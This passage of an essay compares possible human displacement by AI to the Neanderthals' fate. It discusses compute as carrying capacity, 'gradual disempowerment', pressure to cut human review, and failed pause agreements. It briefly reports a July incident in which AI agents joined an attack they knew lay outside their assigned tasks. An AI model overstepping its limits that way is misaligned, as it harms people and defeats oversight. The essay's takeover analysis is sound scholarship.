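Chance alone is unlikely to displace about eight billion people, because drift is slow in large populations. But numbers and a steady inflow of newcomers, which determine the outcome in the neutral models, could both matter for AI.

For AI systems, computing power and electricity set the carrying capacity. If the computers can do C calculations per second and each running copy needs c, at most C/c copies can run at once. If engineers halve c, the same computers can run twice as many copies, much as better techniques let the same land feed more people in the model by Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki.

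AI systems also reach their carrying capacity far sooner than people do. A human population takes decades to double, but a company can start more copies of an AI system as soon as it has free computers. Once those computers are in use, growth depends on how fast people build chips, data centres and power stations. If AI systems' output relative to people's doubled every year, their share of the total would rise from 1% to 99% in about 13 years, by the same growth-rate calculation used for the Neanderthals.

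A shortage of chips or energy could slow AI progress. Anthropic considers it possible but unlikely that such a shortage will make progress level off, according to The Decoder. METR saw no evidence of serious obstacles to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but according to Infobae, it had changed its mind about this several times and has no confidence in the conclusion.

People control this carrying capacity, but not equally. Chipmakers, companies that own or rent data centres, electricity suppliers and governments all have some control over it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the United States should keep its limits on exports to China while seeking cooperation on safety. Amodei heads Anthropic, which benefits when foreign rivals have fewer chips. Most people have no direct say in how companies use their computing power. In a sample week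 in July, Anthropic gave about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development to safety work, according to Raj.

Competition for resources could also affect people who never deal with AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter that demand from AI is pushing up the price of computers. People can manage with fewer computers, but not without land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outcompete people for both, making even necessities unaffordable while the overall economy grows.

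A steady inflow of AI systems could matter even if they were no better than the people they replaced. Suppose that each year 2% of the jobs still held by people pass to AI systems and none ever return. AI systems would hold half the jobs after about 34 years. If 2% of the jobs held by AI systems also went back to people each year, people would always keep at least half. As in the model of one-way migration from Africa, the long-run outcome depends most on whether there is any movement in the other direction. Companies that close training programmes and dismiss experienced staff make it harder for jobs to return to people.

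### Displacement through institutions

Kulveit and colleagues give the most detailed account of how people could lose control without an attack. In this process, which they call gradual disempowerment, AI systems don't need to seek power or coordinate with each other.

They start from the observation that economies and governments today mostly serve people's interests, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting companies. The other is that these institutions need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and people have money mainly because firms need their work.

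If AI systems did the work, less money would go to workers, and firms would have less reason to produce what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would depend less on its citizens and so have less reason to represent them. These changes could reinforce each other. A company that gains by replacing people can spend some of its profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

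Competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that doesn't. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the slowest step at Anthropic. If human review took up a tenth of the original working time and AI did everything else instantly, the work could go at most ten times faster. To go faster still, the company would have to review less or give the reviewing to AI as well.

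Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than before but control a shrinking share of the economy. If the economy grew tenfold and people's share fell from all of it to a fifth, they would have twice as much as before, but AI-run businesses could outbid them four to one for land. In the absolute case, people can no longer afford basic necessities, which could end in extinction. Chimpanzees today are closer to the relative case, and the Neanderthals are a precedent for the absolute one.

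This account resembles the competition models of the replacement, except that the people who stand to lose are also the ones who decide to give work to AI systems because they are cheaper. Neanderthals did not choose to have Homo sapiens hunt for them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh assume, explicitly or implicitly, that technical progress in AI will continue without interruption. The assumption matters because Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires AI systems to become more competitive than people in almost every role. If progress stopped while firms and governments still needed many people, those people would keep their bargaining power. Recent measurements show no sign of such a stop, but they cover only a few years, and institutions would probably change more slowly than AI models.

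The argument is also weak in moving from the loss of one protection to the loss of the rest. Voters could tax AI profits and share out the proceeds while they still have the power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that public payments or shares in companies might let people benefit from growth, but they expect economic power to wear down political power over time. They make a good case that people would lose the protection they have always had from others needing their work. They are less convincing that voting and law would fail without it, since people who see the change coming have a strong reason to defend both.

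### How the two cases differ

The Neanderthals did nothing to bring Homo sapiens to Europe, whereas people build AI systems and decide whether to make them, how many there are and what they are like. This difference shrinks as AI does more of the building. At Anthropic, people still supervised all of that work in August 2026. If AI systems designed their successors without supervision, people would no longer decide what those successors were like.

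Developers also train AI systems on human writing, so these systems absorb much of human culture from the start, whereas Neanderthals and Homo sapiens had lived mostly apart for half a million years when they met. A shared culture may make AI systems easier to understand and more inclined to respect human values. It doesn't prevent competition, though, because training on human writing also prepares these systems well for the jobs that people do. The analogy therefore still holds for competition, and this training may even strengthen it.

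Developers choose what AI systems should aim for, whereas Neanderthals had no influence over what Homo sapiens wanted. This difference weakens the analogy to the extent that training gives systems the intended aims. The July incident shows that training doesn't do this reliably yet, because agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Kulveit and colleagues add that obedient systems would not solve the problem they describe, since a company can lawfully tell them to replace its workers. Developers may also choose objectives that other people would not.

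People's clearest advantage over the Neanderthals is that they own the computers and power stations that AI systems need. If Neanderthals had been able to withhold all food from Homo sapiens, they would not have been replaced. But only owners and governments can directly withhold electricity from AI systems, and they may have strong reasons not to. A hospital or bank that can't function without AI, for example, can't easily switch it off. Kulveit and colleagues also raise the possibility that some AI systems will effectively own themselves. If that happened, people would lose the advantage of ownership.

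People can also agree on rules before they are displaced, whereas Neanderthals could not organise a response across a continent. In principle this greatly weakens the analogy, but the record so far is poor. In 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of at least six months in AI work, and more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed the request, but developers carried on. Anthropic promised that year to halt work that might be dangerous, but the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports that it has since loosened the promise and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

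Agreeing to pause AI development is harder than agreeing to trade. In the trade model by Horan and colleagues, once most people trade, a person who refuses only loses. With a pause, a company that secretly continues while the others stop gains the most, so the others have little reason to trust a promise they can't check. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

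Proposals since then have focused on checks and on slowing AI development. In November 2026, Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside each company, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people. According to Clark, about 1,300 employees, many from the leading laboratories, have asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. But Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules in September. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with outside evaluators, which makes it harder for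 the company to break an agreement in secret but does not limit companies that refuse to let evaluators in.
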